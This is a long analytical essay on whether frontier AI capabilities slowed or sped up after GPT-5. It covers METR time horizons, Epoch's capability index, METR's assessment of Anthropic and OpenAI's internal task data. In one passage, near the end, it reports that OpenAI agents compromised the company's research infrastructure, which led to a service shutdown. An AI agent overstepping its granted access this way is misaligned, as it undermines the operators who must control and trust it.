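The most explicit forecast of a slowdown comes from *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* by Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), three researchers at the University of Pennsylvania. They reanalyzed METR's time horizons for 15 models, each the best of its time, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which OpenAI released in November 2025. METR had fitted an exponential curve, and Ge and colleagues wanted to show that a curve that levels off was also plausible. They say continued exponential growth is plausible too.

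Ge and colleagues first fit a single S-shaped curve to the horizons. Such a curve rises at an increasing rate until its inflection point, then slows. METR had reported that an S-curve fitted to its data would bend only in the distant future, but Ge and colleagues got an inflection point of June 6, 2025, already eight months in the past.

Their main model has two parts:

h = γ₁ · b(d) · (1 + γ₂ · r(d))

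Here h is the time horizon and d the release date. The function b describes base ability, r describes reasoning ability, and γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each contributes. For a model without reasoning, r is zero. In the version they favor, b and r are both S-curves.

Because the parts multiply, a new technology can keep the total growing while an old one levels off. Ge and colleagues prove this for a simplified case, a product of evenly spaced S-curves. With two curves, the product at first grows like e^(2x), where x is time. It grows like e^x after the older technology matures, and is nearly flat after the newer one does. In their account, larger models and more data produced the early growth until high costs ended it, and reasoning then took over. Exponential growth would continue only if another breakthrough of the same size followed.

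In the paper's simplified case, a product of S-curves, the percentage growth rate can only fall, but METR's doubling times became shorter after reasoning models arrived. The paper does not discuss this conflict. The fitted model avoids it because its reasoning term starts from 1 and can raise the growth rate for a while. So the theorem illustrates the idea of overlapping waves but does not explain the acceleration in the data.

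The fit puts the inflection point for base ability at November 21, 2024, and for reasoning at June 6, 2026. The resulting forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 3, 2026, then levels off while METR's curve keeps climbing.

It is unclear how reliable these dates are. The two-part model has a root-mean-square error of about 14 minutes against the measured horizons, compared with 18 for METR's exponential and only 5 for the single S-curve. But the researchers scored every curve on the data they had used to fit it, and they acknowledge that their model has more parameters. They also fitted the single S-curve to minimize this error, while METR minimized errors in the logarithm of the horizon. Measuring errors in minutes gives the latest AI models nearly all the weight, because a curve that is wrong by a factor of two is off by about five minutes for GPT-4 and by more than an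 hour for GPT-5.

The split between base and reasoning ability is even less well supported. The last model in the data without reasoning is a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024, a month before the supposed inflection point of base ability. For later models, METR observed only the product of the two parts, so the fit relies on their assumed shapes to separate them. The inflection point of reasoning is more than six months after the last data point and is estimated from at most seven reasoning models.

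The single S-curve soon proved wrong. An S-curve reaches half its final height at its inflection point, which this one places in June 2025. o3 and GPT-5, released on either side of that date, had time horizons of roughly one and a half and two and a quarter hours, so the curve implies a ceiling of three to four and a half hours. METR's revised estimate for GPT-5 would put the ceiling at no more than about seven hours on the newer scale, but Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in early 2026.

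The two-part model is harder to dismiss. Doubling GPT-5's time horizon every seven months gives roughly seven hours by July 2026, or ten and a half on the newer scale. Opus 4.6 passed that level months early, so the forecasts from both this model and METR's long-run exponential were too low. That error doesn't settle whether the model is right about a plateau. Reasoning could nearly double the horizon again even after its inflection point, and METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours, so time horizons may be unable to show whether the predicted leveling-off has begun.

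Other measures show no sign of it yet. In METR's October 2026 assessment of Anthropic, the capability scores of the company's models were rising by about 29 points a year. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the graph and found that the scores also fit a jump when Anthropic's Mythos models arrived, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. A jump would make the underlying trend less dramatic, but a steeper slope after it is the opposite of what Ge and colleagues predicted. Still, October is only four months after their inflection point, and an S-curve bends gradually, so a slowdown might not be visible yet.

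### The price of longer reasoning

A company pays to train a model once, but it pays for reasoning every time someone asks a question. If longer reasoning raises the cost of an answer from 1 cent to 10 cents, ten billion answers cost an extra $900 million. Gains that depend on ever longer reasoning could therefore become too expensive well before they stop being technically possible. Ord argues that the cost of the best performance is rising exponentially, and that some models already cost nearly as much per hour of work as a person.

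Prices per token don't show how much longer reasoning adds to the cost of an answer. GPT-5's price per token was about 90% below GPT-4's, but if a reasoning model writes eleven times as many tokens to answer the same question, the answer costs about as much as before.

The price of a fixed level of capability, by contrast, has been falling by roughly 90% a year. At that rate, a task that costs $1,000 when a model first manages it costs $100 a year later and $10 a year after that. High prices would then delay the use of a new ability by a year or two, but not prevent it.

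On the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, for example, Claude Opus 4.5 needed about a fifth as many tokens as Claude Sonnet 4.5 had needed two months earlier for similarly high scores. Each token cost up to 1.7 times as much, so the same work cost about a third as much as before. This is a single comparison over a short period, so it isn't grounds for expecting the cost of the same work to fall threefold every two months.

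A customer can't get the newer abilities by running an older model for longer. On ten-minute tasks, GPT-5 costs slightly more than GPT-4o. On two-hour tasks, GPT-4o can't match GPT-5 at any price, because its performance has already leveled off. Longer reasoning accounts for part of the improvement since 2024, but the models also became much better at reasoning.

### What could keep the trend going

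The catch-up argument is about compute, but reinforcement learning also uses up problems. A model learns as little from a problem it solves on every attempt as from one it fails on every attempt. Developers therefore need a steady supply of harder environments, meaning tasks with the tools to attempt them and a way to check the result. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, estimates that the companies spend single-digit billions of dollars on data made by people. A good new set of environments can raise capability even if the compute for reinforcement learning stays the same.

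Skeptics answer that this, too, is a one-time improvement. A company can replace forum posts with worked proofs by mathematicians only once, and experts' time is scarce and expensive. Models could write and check many of the new environments, which would ease the shortage in mathematics and code but help less in law or management, where no program can grade the answers.

Better pretraining also increases the supply of problems useful for reinforcement learning. If a base model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, the chance of at least one success in 64 attempts is 0.6%, so training on that problem is nearly useless. If a better base model solves it once in 100 attempts, the chance is 47%. The renewed fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss in 2026 should make many problems that were too hard before useful for training. It also contradicts Ge and colleagues' assumption that base ability had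 permanently leveled off.

Better algorithms are the third way around the limit, because the argument applies only to raw compute. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote on December 4 that most of the Claude models released in 2026 each took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and that many recent gains came from better algorithms, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). The figure includes reinforcement learning, as backslashN points out in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). McCandlish added that outsiders generally overestimate how much compute Anthropic uses for training.

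So at least one leading company has been improving its models quickly without enormous training runs. But "most" leaves room for exceptions. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov notes that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, which are the ones at the frontier, may well have used more compute. McCandlish's figures also cover only the training of the finished models, not the experiments behind better algorithms, which can take a lot of compute too.

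A skeptic could call each of these extensions another one-time boost, and gw has already explained the 2026 fall in loss as the release of a two-year backlog. But a trend can consist entirely of one-time boosts, as long as new ones keep arriving. Ge and colleagues accept this, and write that the question becomes whether to expect another breakthrough as large as reasoning, which can't be determined from their curves. The hypothesis can be tested only if its supporters say in advance when the next boost will fail to arrive, as these researchers did for mid-2026.

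Outsiders could better test the catch-up argument if labs disclosed more about their compute. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of how the company allocates its compute. The test would require each model's capability score and its split of compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning has stayed near half of that compute for a year and models still gain as much from it as before, the gains did not come mainly from reinforcement learning compute catching up with pretraining.

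OpenAI's overall trend is no longer a fair test, because its pretraining is improving at the same time. A better test would compare newer models that have the same pretraining loss, as GPT-4o and o3 were compared, and measure how much the later ones gain over the earlier ones. Ivanov has already done this for open-weight models. If the yearly gain at the leading companies shrinks towards zero in 2027, the boost was a one-time event. If it holds steady, new environments and better algorithms have replaced the growth that came from catching up.

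## Has measured capability slowed or sped up since GPT-5?

No major measure shows that the best models have improved more slowly since GPT-5 than before it. Their improvement would have slowed if the boost from reinforcement learning had faded by 2026. Researchers disagree about whether progress has stayed at the faster pace it reached in 2024 or has sped up again since late 2025.

### Eight curves and four measures

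In April 2026, Epoch AI tested four measures for a change of pace: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on the WeirdML V2 benchmark. In WeirdML V2, a model writes programs that classify data, with five attempts and no outside tools.

The researchers fitted eight curves to each measure. The slowest was a straight line, which means progress at a constant rate. Another was a line that could change slope once, and a third used separate lines for reasoning models and other models. The remaining five get steeper over time, and the fastest, a hyperbola, reaches infinity at a finite date.

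A flexible curve will fit past data closely whether or not it describes the real trend, so Epoch AI judged the curves by their predictions. For the ECI, it fitted each curve to the models released up to June 2024 and measured how far the curve's predictions were from the scores of the next six months. It then added the next model, refitted the curves and repeated the test until no models were left, a method called expanding-window cross-validation. This avoids a weakness in the work of Ge and colleagues, who scored their S-curves on the same data they had fitted them to.

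The two separate lines predicted best across three of the four measures. Reasoning models started from a higher level than other models and then improved two to three times as fast. On the ECI, Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Some of the steeper curves did about as well on individual measures, so the study can't establish a precise rate.

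The result held when the researchers used only record-setting models, when they used all the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and when they replaced the separate releases with a value for every day. The last check matters because frequent releases can look like faster progress even when the underlying pace is the same.

Most of this acceleration came before GPT-5. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI found that progress on the ECI sped up by 90% in April 2024 and growth in time horizons by 40% in October 2024. OpenAI previewed o1 between those dates. April is too early for reasoning models to have caused the ECI speedup, so either that date is off by some months or something else contributed.

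For the period since GPT-5, the April study therefore supports the narrower conclusion that the faster line from 2024 was still predicting well in early 2026. The study was also better suited to finding acceleration than a slowdown. Only the line with a movable break could have bent downward after reasoning models arrived, and none of the eight curves could level off gradually. A marked slowdown would still have been detectable, because the steeper curves would have overestimated scores and predicted them less accurately than the straight line.

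A single straight line fit the WeirdML V2 results best, with no sign of acceleration. Epoch AI suggests that companies have not aimed their recent reinforcement learning at restricted conditions like those in WeirdML V2. It also notes that its data included only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which makes a change in the trend hard to detect.

The other three measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, the fields best suited to reinforcement learning, and Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work whose results are harder to check. But WeirdML V2 is also a programming test, so the important difference may be whether developers train for the conditions being tested, and for some programming they don't.

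### Longer tasks, less certain horizons

In METR's update of November 20, 2026, Kinniment and colleagues estimate that time horizons double about every 3.6 months, a tenfold increase every year. That is about twice as fast as the seven-month doubling time METR originally reported for 2019 to 2025. But the new figure lies between METR's two January estimates, 131 days (4.3 months) for models since 2023 and 89 days (2.9 months) for models since 2024, so it doesn't by itself show a further speedup since GPT-5.

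GPT-5's revised horizon was 3 hours 34 minutes in August 2025. Fifteen months later, the best model would have a horizon of about 16 hours at the old pace of doubling every seven months, and about 64 hours at the new pace of doubling every 3.6 months. METR could not have told these outcomes apart with its older tasks, which are unreliable above 16 hours.

The November update therefore added tasks that should take people far longer than any in the old set, and tasks that are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some of the new tasks require judgment, and models remain weaker at those than at coding.

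Long tasks are difficult to build and time well. For its January version, METR added 73 tasks from its own collection that had passed its quality checks since the original paper. It removed 15 old tasks and revised 53 others, usually because the instructions were confusing, the scoring had errors or a model could cheat. To time a task, METR gives skilled professionals the same instructions and tools as the AI agents and asks them to work as fast as they can. Having three people attempt a 60-hour task takes roughly 180 hours of expert work, and some of them may give up. METR had human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the rest. The original set had only 14 such tasks, but 6 of them had human times.

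The estimates also depend on fewer tasks as models improve. When a model solves most of the tasks in the set, its fitted success curve crosses 50% in a range with few or no tasks, so a handful of successes or failures can move that crossing a long way.

METR's 95% confidence interval for GPT-5's time horizon runs from 117 to 480 minutes, or about two doublings. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released about six months after GPT-5, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval covers about 3.6 doublings, or 13 months of progress at METR's current rate. The Opus 4.6 estimate alone is therefore not enough to refute a claim that progress paused for half a year.

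The human times also have problems. METR leaves out the people who failed a task, most of whom would presumably have needed longer than those who finished. ErnestScribbler found that counting the failures would raise the models' horizons by 28–47%. Uncertainty in the human times also widens the confidence intervals by 14%. Neither correction changes the doubling time much, because both affect old and new models similarly.

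A different flaw could affect the trend itself. METR assumes that each doubling of task length adds the same amount of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) drops this assumption and uses the results of 26 models on 228 tasks to estimate how difficulty depends on length. Difficulty for AI barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes, and outside that range it rises about as METR assumes. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

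The leading models crossed the easy stretch between GPT-4, which had a revised horizon of 3.5 minutes in 2023, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached an hour in early 2025. Part of the apparent acceleration in 2024 may therefore come from the tasks rather than the models. The same flaw can't explain growth since GPT-5, because that growth started well above 30 minutes. An unchanged doubling time across the two periods would mean that the models have been improving faster in the later one.

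### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence for a second speedup comes from one company. METR sent the equivalent of two and a half full-time evaluators to Anthropic for eleven weeks, ending in late October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the evaluators interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

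The public part of the case rests on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. According to the explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them Anthropic's own. Few results connect the internal benchmarks to the public ones, so AECI scores can't be compared directly with Epoch AI's.

METR found that Anthropic's scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before it, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny reports that the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 across the alternative analyses METR tried. METR judges that the pace of progress has roughly doubled, but it would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3.

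The ratio falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR says the gap may exist because Anthropic's older scores were too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarized the finding by saying that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's estimate is narrower, covering only well-specified tasks, where success is easy to define.

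METR guesses that AI help with research accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

Outsiders can't check most of this because of Anthropic's redactions, although METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

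Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the missing parts include METR's reasons for attributing the speedup mostly to AI. They also include METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI). dprkay points out that one Anthropic researcher told METR that they favored a factor other than AI as the explanation for the speedup, and that Anthropic redacted the factor. Two of the 11 researchers whom METR quotes mentioned hiring as a major cause.

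A reader can therefore examine the 1.9 but has to take the 80% on trust.

### How much AI would have to help

Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. She worked out how much AI would have to speed up researchers in order to double a company's progress. Suppose that progress is the sum of two rates, c from growth in training compute and a from better algorithms. If compute keeps growing at the same rate, and total progress doubles, then the new rate from algorithms, a′, has to satisfy

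c + a′ = 2(c + a), so a′/a = 2 + c/a

Algorithms must now improve three times as fast if they and compute used to contribute equally, or 2.5 times as fast if algorithms used to contribute twice as much as compute. Cotra estimates about 2.5 to 3 times, then widens the range to 2 to 3 times because the size of the speedup and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumes labor and compute for experiments matter equally, so the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labor. To double or triple that rate without extra compute, a company would need four to nine times as much labor. Because easy improvements run out sooner when research goes faster, she raises the current figure to about ten times. Her estimate fits informal reports from Anthropic's staff, who say internal models give them an uplift of about 12 times.

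The agreement gives METR's conclusion some support, but the calculation depends heavily on its assumptions. If labor counted for only a third of the research effort, the first range would be 8 to 27 times instead of 4 to 9. Informal self-reports are not a reliable check on an estimate that varies this much. The calculation does show how strong METR's claim is, because an AI tool that only doubled each researcher's output would fall far short of doubling the company's progress.

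Anthropic's own assessment is similar to METR's. In the registration statement for its share sale, it wrote that it "may imminently meet" its safety policy's threshold for dramatic acceleration. The threshold is met when progress reaches twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

### A late gain from reinforcement learning

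nostalgebraist's alternative, again, is that Anthropic's speedup is the gain from large-scale reinforcement learning that OpenAI had already had in 2024. When nostalgebraist separated the ECI record by company, the industry's acceleration in 2024 turned out to be almost entirely OpenAI's, and Anthropic's models showed no speedup until late 2025. That later speedup is visible in Epoch AI's public scores without any internal models. Anthropic had been improving slightly faster than OpenAI before either speedup, and it is slightly faster now as well.

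METR's lower figure for all developers fits this explanation. The earlier trend in the combined data already includes OpenAI's speedup, so a similar gain at Anthropic adds less to it.

OpenAI's record also fits poorly with METR's reading. Its researchers rely heavily on AI. By mid-August 2026, dprkay notes, a researcher at the 90th percentile was using about $7,500 worth of tokens a day, twice as much as five weeks earlier. If such help doubles the pace of progress, OpenAI's capability scores should have begun to show a second speedup. So far only its pretraining loss has shown a break in trend in 2026. OpenAI may be some months behind Anthropic in using AI effectively for research, but this is a guess.

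Like nostalgebraist, METR thinks factors other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025, but they disagree about what has sustained the faster pace since then. A gain from reinforcement learning should steepen the trend line once, after which it stays straight or eventually returns towards the old pace. Help from AI should grow as the models improve, so the line should keep getting steeper. dprkay's best guess is that Anthropic progressed at about 1.5 times its old pace for much of 2026 and has only recently reached twice its old pace. That would favor METR's explanation, but dprkay also allows that the whole change may be noise.

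### A single jump

Anthropic may also have made one large jump without changing its pace. Mowshowitz accepts that the public models could support this case. Anthropic calculated a trend of 13.6 AECI points a year from its models up to Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Mythos Preview, the first of a larger family of models, scored 5.8 points above that trend, or about five months ahead of it. Claude Opus 4.7, released later, scored only 1.0 point above the trend, within the margin of error.

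A jump like this can look like acceleration even if the pace is the same before and after it. The total gain in a year that includes the jump is 13.6 + 5.8 = 19.4 points, or 1.4 times the usual gain.

METR's answer is based on scores from models that Anthropic has not released. According to Mowshowitz, these scores rule out a single jump followed by a return to the old pace, and the most recent ones raise the estimated speedup from Anthropic's previous figure of about 1.7 times to 1.9 times. dprkay agrees that METR has ruled out a jump alone. After allowing for a jump, dprkay fitted a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. That figure rises to 1.69 if the new slope starts ten weeks after Mythos, to allow time for the model to affect research. Most of the acceleration therefore remains even if Mythos was a jump.

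Still, there are only a few unreleased models, and they may not be independent evidence. Two of them have the same dates as public models and score within 1.7 points of them, so dprkay thinks each pair comes from the same pretrained model.

Including unreleased models can also make a trend look steeper than it is. Suppose scores rise steadily by 15 points a year, and every model is plotted at its release date except the newest, which is plotted three months before its release. The newest score will then be nearly four points above the line, and a year's progress will appear 25% faster than it was. An error of that size could account for some of the 1.9 but not most of it.

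Nostalgebraist accepts that Anthropic's slope has changed but disputes the reason. The unreleased models do not help settle that dispute. Figures for how much compute Anthropic used for reinforcement learning on each model would help more.

### Predictions made after GPT-5

A simpler test is to compare newer models with trends published soon after GPT-5, before those models were released. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, from late 2025, Ho and colleagues estimated that the best models were gaining 0.55 units a year on the ECI's original scale. The gap between o1 and GPT-5 was 0.37 units on that scale and is 7.3 points on the current one, so 0.55 units is about 11 points. Adding 11 points a year to GPT-5's score of 150 predicts the best models' score at any later date, and the researchers' formula for time horizons converts that score into hours.

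| Model | Months after GPT-5 | Predicted from the earlier trend | Later estimate, with confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3½ | 153 ECI points | 154 (151.5 to 158.4) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3½ | 5.5 hours | 4.9 hours (2.7 to 10.4) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 | 8.3 hours | 12 hours (5.3 to 66) |

The score for Gemini 3 Pro comes from Epoch AI, and the horizon for Opus 4.5 is METR's corrected figure as listed in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. All three predictions fall within the confidence intervals. If progress had plateaued at GPT-5, the predictions would have been too high, by more each month. The result for Opus 4.6 was instead well above its prediction, but its confidence interval is so wide that this is only weak evidence against a plateau.

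The longer trends are consistent with this. Epoch AI's rate of 14 points a year since September 2024 is somewhat faster than the extrapolated 11. The extrapolation also implies that time horizons double every 4.1 months, close to METR's 3.6. In November 2026, nostalgebraist, who doubts that AI is speeding up AI research, said the best ECI scores had followed a roughly straight line since the break in 2024.

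People who adjusted the trend by judgment did no better than the trend. On January 14, 2026, Cotra forecast that the best time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would be below 40 hours. METR's long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours, and she had raised her estimate in case progress had sped up. By March 5, after METR had measured Opus 4.6, she considered her forecast much too conservative. If the best time horizon doubled every 3.6 months, it would grow from Opus 4.5's 4.9 hours to 49 hours within a year.

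METR's assessment of Anthropic then surprised several people who follow the subject closely. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by only 15–30% in 2026, and METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Davidson called the report a strong reason to expect AI to automate AI research sooner, because models were helping more than he had realized and improving faster.

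The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, revised its forecasts on November 10 in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All its authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the author with the earliest forecast gave this only a 50% chance of happening before 2029. They also put the chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

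These forecasts don't measure capability, and they aren't independent, because the AI Futures Project's main evidence is the estimate that AI is already speeding up Anthropic's research, and Davidson was responding to the same finding. If that speedup turns out to be mostly a late gain from reinforcement learning, both will have changed their forecasts too much. Greenblatt had moved his forecasts in the opposite direction only 15 months earlier, in August 2025.

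## Do gains on tests carry over to real work?

Most of the evidence that AI has kept improving since GPT-5 comes from tests, and people can only build a test from tasks they know how to score. The skeptics with the strongest case today accept that scores are rising but doubt that higher scores mean much in ordinary jobs, where instructions are vague and nobody may know for months whether the work was any good.

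Some of the doubt concerns the tests themselves. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on SWE-bench, the benchmark of real software problems on which GPT-5 far outscored GPT-4 Turbo. Models can identify the faulty file from a bug's description alone far more often for software in the benchmark than for other software, which suggests they have memorized some of it. Leaked solutions and weak checks may also have inflated scores severalfold. Findings like these show that a score is too high, but not how well the same model does at work. In the fall of 2026, OpenAI and Google published figures that allow a rough comparison.

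### Minutes instead of hours

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), by the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam, compares two estimates of the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time. One converts a model's ECI score into a time horizon like METR's. The other is based on what OpenAI and Google report about AI use inside their own companies. For the same models, the converted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. The horizons in the original *AI 2027* scenario were more than 110 times as long as either company's.

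The gap is even wider if the comparison uses the leading model at the time. Naam puts the best converted horizon on September 1 at 26.7 hours, more than three working days. That is 133 times the central estimate for OpenAI (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the one for Google (about 9 minutes).

He adds that the gap is growing. From June to October, OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly than either *AI 2027* or extrapolations of METR's chart would predict. He blames the way people build benchmarks. If a computer has to mark each attempt as a success or a failure, benchmarks end up with clear-cut tasks rather than messy ones.

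METR has made a similar point about its own tasks. All of them are self-contained and none involves interaction with a person, whereas most work that takes people months requires collaboration. METR therefore sees no right answer to whether a model with a three-year horizon could do a three-year project with ordinary feedback from a manager or entirely alone.

Naam does not think AI has plateaued. His September essay, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), predicts "incredibly rapid AI progress" by the standards of nearly any other technology. He argues against forecasts that AI will improve itself in a runaway loop, and he estimates that the loop would have to be 5–10 times stronger just to sustain itself.

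### What OpenAI counted

OpenAI's data come from real sessions in which its researchers gave work to coding agents. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 6, 2026), an AI classifier judged whether the agent had succeeded, and the company grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would have needed. OpenAI left out sessions whose outcome was uncertain.

METR, by contrast, times people on many of its tasks. An error in OpenAI's time estimates would shift the horizon based on them by the same factor, so if the estimates were half of what people really need, the 12 minutes should be 24. To produce a 33-fold gap, the estimates would have to be too low by a factor of 33.

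Success rates generally rose from January to July at several levels of difficulty. But in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, a researcher had to step in at least once. In those cases the agent may still have saved the researcher most of a day, but it did not work autonomously.

This helps explain how OpenAI could announce in the same report that it had built an "automated research intern." OpenAI used the term for a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Such a system can still have a short time horizon at 80% reliability, especially if many of its tasks are poorly defined.

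On November 18, OpenAI published a second *Research acceleration* report (2026), subtitled "The jagged frontier." According to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, agents now finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models, so a single average time horizon hides large differences between kinds of work.

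A logistic curve that passes through 80% success at 12 minutes and 46% at about three hours crosses 50% at roughly two hours. The 50% horizon would then be about 11 times as long as the 80% one, compared with four to six times on METR's tasks. So the gap Naam found at 80% is roughly twice what it would have been at 50%. The two success rates come from different months and may be based on different definitions of success, so this estimate is rough.

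Naam takes his Google figures from the company's documentation for its Gemini 4 Argon model. In line with his argument, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, and that some parts of the work were becoming automated while people remained involved.

### Three objections to the comparison

In an addendum, Naam considers three objections, one of which is that the ECI may be the wrong basis for estimating a time horizon. The conversion is exponential, so it magnifies errors. In Ho and colleagues' formula, the horizon doubles with every 3.7 points on the current scale. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so the scores would have to be almost 19 points too high to explain all of it. That is well over a year of progress, which is too large an error to be ordinary noise.

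The conversion is a bigger worry than the scores. Ho and colleagues fitted their formula to 50%-success horizons of a few hours at most. A horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success is far outside that range and too long for METR's older tasks to confirm. Naam's criticism therefore applies more to people who extend METR's trend than to the horizons METR has measured.

Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead. Naam uses hardly any of Anthropic's data, because it has published less detail than OpenAI. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in pace would be consistent with a large lead, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence. But a lead could explain only the part of the 133-fold gap that comes from using the best model from any company. It could not explain the 33-fold gap, because Naam compared OpenAI's models with OpenAI's own results to calculate it.

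The objection about impossible tasks is more damaging than it looks. Some requests ask for data that doesn't exist or a result that isn't true, and no worker could complete them. If m is the share of such tasks, the success curve becomes

P(success) = (1 − m)·σ(β·(log h − log t))

where h is the horizon on the possible tasks and t the task's length, as before. Suppose m is 15%. To succeed on 80% of all tasks, an agent now has to succeed on 0.80/0.85, or 94%, of the possible ones. The odds of success must rise from 4 to 1 to 16 to 1, which on a logistic curve is twice as far from the 50% point. If the 80% horizon was a fifth of the 50% horizon, the new one is a twenty-fifth.

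So a modest share of impossible requests would make the agent's 80% horizon look one-fifth of its true length, but would shorten its 50% horizon by only about a third. If more than 20% of requests were impossible, the agent would have no 80% horizon, however good it was. OpenAI's exclusion of uncertain outcomes probably removes some impossible tasks, but not those the agent plainly failed.

Impossible tasks and errors in the estimated human times could together explain much of the 33-fold gap, but impossible tasks would have to be unusually common to explain all of it. Newsroom America also reports that OpenAI found its models did worse on tasks from employees than on METR's original tasks, which OpenAI considers easier and more verifiable. There is therefore fairly good evidence that AI is much less reliable at OpenAI's everyday research than its benchmark results suggest.

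### A low level or slow progress?

Progress can be rapid despite a gap in level. If internal horizons doubled every 3.6 months, as METR estimates for its own tasks, a 33-fold gap would amount to a delay of a year and a half. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis showed that METR's trend is also more certain than its levels.

The claim of slow progress depends on the few months between June and October. At METR's pace, a horizon would slightly more than double in four months. On the curve sketched above, that would raise success on two-to-four-hour tasks from 46% to about 57%.

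A change in what researchers delegate could hide a rise of that size. OpenAI reports that they have been giving agents longer and higher-level tasks. Suppose an agent's success rate on the usual tasks rises from 50% to 60%, and in response researchers add harder tasks, on which it succeeds 30% of the time. If the harder tasks make up a third of the total, the overall rate is still 50% (two thirds of 60% plus one third of 30%). Sorting tasks by length only partly corrects for this, because one three-hour task can be much harder than another.

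OpenAI's working conditions also changed during the same months. On July 20 it shut down the container service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It later restored the service with significant new restrictions. Nobody has shown that these changes lowered the agents' success rates, but they make June and October harder to compare.

One result suggests the opposite. If OpenAI's tasks resemble METR's, a horizon near 12 minutes falls within the easy stretch Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes, where even a small improvement should have lengthened it quickly. Slow growth there would be a worse sign than slow growth at several hours.

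Naam's data are good evidence that agents' usefulness is still low, but they only weakly support the claim that progress is slow. Researchers' own tasks are the right way to judge how useful agents are now. To measure how fast agents improve, OpenAI could set aside a few hundred of those tasks and give the same ones to each new model.

### Sixty thousand judgments by workers

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) looked far beyond software. The MIT team started with O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalog of what people do in their jobs, and had GPT-4 select tasks on which a language model might save at least 10% of a worker's time. This gave 6,648 tasks, and the team collected 12,078 specific examples of them. Most examples would take a person one to ten hours, and each went to five of the study's 41 models.

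People with experience in the job then rated the answers from 1 to 9 by how a manager would judge them. A score of 7 meant that the answer met the minimum standard without edits, 8 that it matched an average worker's, and 9 that it was better. Across more than 60,000 ratings, 60% of answers scored at least 7, about 50% scored at least 8, and 27% scored 9. Legal work had the lowest share of usable answers, 49.8%. Installation, maintenance and repair had the highest, 69%, but only because the study excluded purely physical tasks.

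The title refers to two ways AI might take over work. If success falls steeply as tasks get longer, each new model suddenly masters tasks that the last one nearly always failed, like a wave crashing over one group of workers at a time. If success falls slowly, AI improves gradually on all tasks together, like a rising tide. METR's software tasks show a steep decline. The MIT team found a slow one, in which making a task ten times as long lowered the chance of success by only about 6.6 percentage points.

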